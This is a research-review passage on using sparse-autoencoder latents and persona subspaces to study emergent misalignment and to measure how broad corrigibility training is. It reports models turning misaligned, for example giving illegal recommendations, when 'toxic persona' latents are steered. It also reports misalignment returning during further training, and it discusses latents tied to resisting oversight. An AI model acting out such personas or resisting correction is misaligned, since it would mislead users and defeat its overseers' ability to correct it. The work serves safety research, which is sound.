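Steering results can depend heavily on the chosen strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that researchers usually steer one latent at one strength, which is a single cell of a larger grid. Their grid varies the strength and compares a single latent, a group of latents and random directions that disturb the activations by a similar amount.

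One study examined a latent in Qwen3-1.7B that fires when the model denies having thoughts or feelings. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its own nature. Strongly suppressing the latent lowered this rate to 3.1%, as the latent's label would predict. Strengthening the latent also lowered the rate, to 34.4% at a moderate strength and to zero at a high one. At the moderate strength, the model often replaced the disclaimer with musings about contemplation and introspection.

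Much of that text was repetitive. Only 12 of 96 answers at the moderate strength passed a strict check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering, although a standard detector for broken text found no problems. The same kind of switch produced less repetitive text in Gemma 2 2B. Moderately suppressing a similar latent there cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% of answers and raised the share written in a collective "we" voice from 5.6% to 100%, while 88.9% of the answers passed the strict check.

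A latent for accepting correction might behave similarly. Strengthening it a little could increase compliance, but strengthening it a lot could make the model write about oversight instead of complying. The researcher should therefore test several strengths in each scenario family and check text quality with more than one measure.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found signs that latents can substitute for one another. They suppressed three Qwen latents related to philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder while the model wrote recipes and other ordinary text. Suppressing any one of them left these tasks intact. Suppressing all three together at the same nominal strength produced 7 answers out of 72 that kept the layout of a recipe but replaced the content with meaningless codes. Random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount produced 6 such answers out of 2,400. Suppressing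 five other groups of three latents never produced that pattern in 360 answers, although it damaged the text in other ways.

Suppressing three latents together is a larger intervention than suppressing one, which weakens the evidence that only the group matters. When the researchers doubled the strength of suppression for a single latent to compensate, the pattern appeared in 1 of 90 answers, and the uncertainty ranges for the single latent and the group slightly overlapped.

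Substitution between latents would still be a serious problem for measuring causal breadth. If three latents can each support accepting a shutdown order, removing any one may have no effect, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that none of them affects the behaviour. Researchers can address this by removing groups of related latents, such as the parts of a split latent, as well as single latents, and comparing each group with matched groups of the same size.

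### Persona latents and what a mean hides

The best-known search for latents that drive a broad change in behaviour concerns emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice in one field and looked for latents that could explain its misbehaviour elsewhere. They started with an autoencoder of 2.1 million latents and narrowed the list in steps:

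1. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose with training.
2. They kept 1,000 of the latents that rose most and steered the original model with each one at a fixed strength.
3. For the latents that caused the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They kept the ten latents with the strongest effects.

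Strengthening any of the ten latents made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing them reduced misalignment in the retrained models. The strongest effect came from a "toxic persona" latent, which fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. The average increase in this latent's activation also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one.

The toxic persona latent ranked tenth by how much its activation rose with training. None of the nine latents that rose more made the final list, but the latent ranked 573rd did, so a large rise is a poor predictor of which latents drive behaviour. The toxic persona latent also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model's misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, but it also shows that a latent's activation can rise without any measured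 change in behaviour.

The ranking gives even less information about breadth, because it averages over all 44 prompts. Ten of those prompts concern health. A latent that rose by 4.4 on the health prompts and not at all on the others would have the same mean rise, 1.0, as a latent that rose by 1.0 on every prompt. The prompts fall into eight categories, including power-seeking, dangerous activities and vulnerable users, so the researchers could have reported the mean rise in each category. Some categories would have been too small to give a reliable mean. The open-ended category, for example, has only two prompts.

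Steering also had uneven effects. On a broader set of questions, strengthening the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas strengthening a latent for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Models trained on different bad data also misbehaved in different ways, and none of their patterns of misbehaviour matched the pattern produced by steering any single latent. Behaviour that looks like one broad disposition may therefore involve several latents with different effects.

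#### Firing rate and effect

Vetter and colleagues repeated this kind of search in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They took the latents that had changed most with training and chose 126 whose labels seemed relevant, such as jailbreak personas and manipulation. Steering with 25 of these caused misalignment. Steering with one latent in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after training on harmful data.

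Neither how much a latent had risen again nor its activation rate predicted how much misalignment it caused. For activation rate, the correlation was only 0.17 (p = 0.43). This is the most direct evidence available that frequent firing and influence on behaviour are separate properties. But the correlation covered only 23 latents, all of which could already cause misalignment, so firing rate may still help find such latents.

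Choosing latents by their labels helped more. In the three models tested, latents chosen by label caused misalignment at average rates of 2.22% to 4.63%, compared with 0.06% to 0.20% for 50 latents picked at random from those that had changed most. Labels are therefore useful for choosing candidates, even though four out of five candidates still failed.

#### Testing on separate prompts and topics

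Wang and colleagues ranked and steered latents on the same 44 prompts. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu separated selection from testing. They selected 20 latents in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the original model with one trained on bad financial advice. They then trained new models on bad advice or code in six fields, penalising any shift of those 20 latents in the misaligned direction.

On prompts that had not been used to choose the latents, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93%. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow training task fell by about 4%. Penalising random latents, or latents chosen only for how much they had changed, reduced misalignment partly or not at all. The chosen latents therefore had an effect that carried over to new prompts and new training topics. This does not establish causal breadth, because the penalty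 could have done little on some kinds of prompt even though the overall rate fell.

Misalignment returned when training continued for more epochs, even under a strong penalty. A new search of the same layer then found other latents that could cause the misalignment. Substitution can therefore also develop during training, so a latent that drives a behaviour in one version of a model may not be needed for that behaviour in a later version.

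### Latents that training weakens

Ranking latents by how much their activation rose leaves out those whose activation fell. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents that fell most when GPT-4o was trained to give bad advice. Many of the most effective ones were related to answering questions and giving advice. Strengthening them restored aligned behaviour, but weakening them in the original model often caused little misalignment.

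If a latent helps prevent misbehaviour but is not the only safeguard, removing it from a well-behaved model may change nothing. The latent would then score low on causal breadth in an ablation test, even if restoring it in a misaligned model had a large effect. Researchers should therefore also strengthen the latent in the model from before corrigibility training and check whether the model accepts more corrections. They should include latents that corrigibility training weakened, because the training may work partly by suppressing resistance.

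Controls for firing can also exclude a latent that affects behaviour. The latent whose activation fell most was most active on the marker that opens every assistant reply, so it would probably fire in every scenario family and on every control prompt, like the always-on latent C. A search based on firing alone would reject it, yet strengthening it reduced both misaligned and incoherent answers to below 1% in every misaligned model tested. OpenAI interprets it as representing the assistant persona as a whole. If corrigibility were part of that persona, the relevant latent might be active all the time, and causal tests might be the only way to find it.

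### Removing a set of directions during training

A disposition could also involve directions that no single latent captures. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a subspace spanned by a few such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. The model read each reply twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking.

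Subspaces from four unrelated fields had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces. Nadaf then trained the model on harmful advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

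The results for each question come close to measuring causal breadth. The model gave at least some misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions after normal training, and none when the subspace was removed during training. But the random subspace was not matched for how much of the model's activity it carried, so it was a weaker control than the matched latents in the work by Hoang and colleagues. The model also stopped giving the harmful advice it was supposed to learn, which may mean that the intervention prevented it from representing a reckless character at all.

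The effect also depended on when Nadaf removed the subspace. Removing it only after training reduced misalignment by about 36% (uncertainty range 17% to 52%). The subspace seems to have been necessary for the behaviour to develop, but it accounted for only part of the behaviour afterwards. The after-training result is the relevant comparison for a finished corrigible model. A partial effect there would be compatible with either a disposition spread over other directions or several additional triggers.

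The same method could produce a direction that tracks corrigibility rather than just the presence of a correction. The model would read the same correction and the same reply twice, once after an instruction describing a speaker who accepts oversight and once after an instruction describing a speaker who resists it. Both versions contain the correction, so a signal for its presence should mostly cancel out.

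### General and narrow solutions as a test of the measures

All these measures would be more trustworthy if researchers had tried them on models in which they already knew whether the learned behaviour was general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point. It compares two solutions to the same kind of harmful training task: a general one, in which the model becomes misaligned across unrelated situations, and a narrow one, in which it learns the harmful task without the wider misbehaviour.

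Both solutions can be represented linearly, each as a direction in the model's activations. Different harmful datasets led to the same general direction. Soligo and colleagues obtained the narrow solution by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities departs from another. They found that the general solution had a lower training loss, was more robust to perturbation, and had more influence on the model's predictions for text like its pre-training data. Training therefore favoured the general solution, even though a narrow one was available.

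In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result. They varied the training schedule to look for alternative solutions, but found no strong runs with better alignment on unrelated questions at a similar or lower training loss. They also describe the misalignment as uneven across questions, so even the general solution may not produce the same behaviour everywhere.

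The evidence doesn't yet show that corrigibility training also favours a general solution. The general solution to harmful training may be easy to learn because pre-training text contains many villains and sarcastic advisers. Nobody has shown that this text contains an equally useful character who accepts correction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also gives reason for caution about the misalignment results themselves. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to undo misalignment quickly, but differences in response length largely explained the effect. It reports only limited evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

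A pair of models, one with each solution, would still provide a test with a known answer. The researcher would apply each breadth measure to both models without knowing which was which. A useful measure should give a higher score to the latents behind the general solution. If a measure gave both models the same score, researchers couldn't use it to answer the question about corrigibility.

The misalignment pair is only a partial match, because it compares a general behaviour with a single narrow one. For corrigibility, the harder comparison is between a general disposition and several triggers that together cover all the tested families. A developer could build that pair by training two models to accept the same eight kinds of correction. The general model would also learn to accept rewrites of these corrections without the usual cues, while the trigger model would learn to ignore them. Both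 would behave alike on the original prompts, but their answers to new cue-free corrections would show whether the training had worked.

Firing rates and entropy might fail this test, because a merged latent like E could fire in every family in the trigger model. A recognition latent could also fire broadly in both models, since the trigger model might detect the cue-free corrections without accepting them. Combining cue-free recall with causal breadth should work better, because the latents that drive acceptance in the trigger model should depend on the cues.

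One pair wouldn't be enough, because an uninformative measure would rank the two models correctly half the time, whereas it would succeed on five independent pairs only about 3% of the time. The pairs should use different training data and random seeds, and the replies within each pair should have similar lengths, so that a measure can't succeed by detecting an incidental difference in the data. Triggers that a developer builds on purpose may be cleaner than those that arise by accident, such as those in the conditional misalignment experiments. A measure that fails on the artificial pairs is therefore unlikely to work on real ones, but a measure that succeeds might still miss messier triggers.
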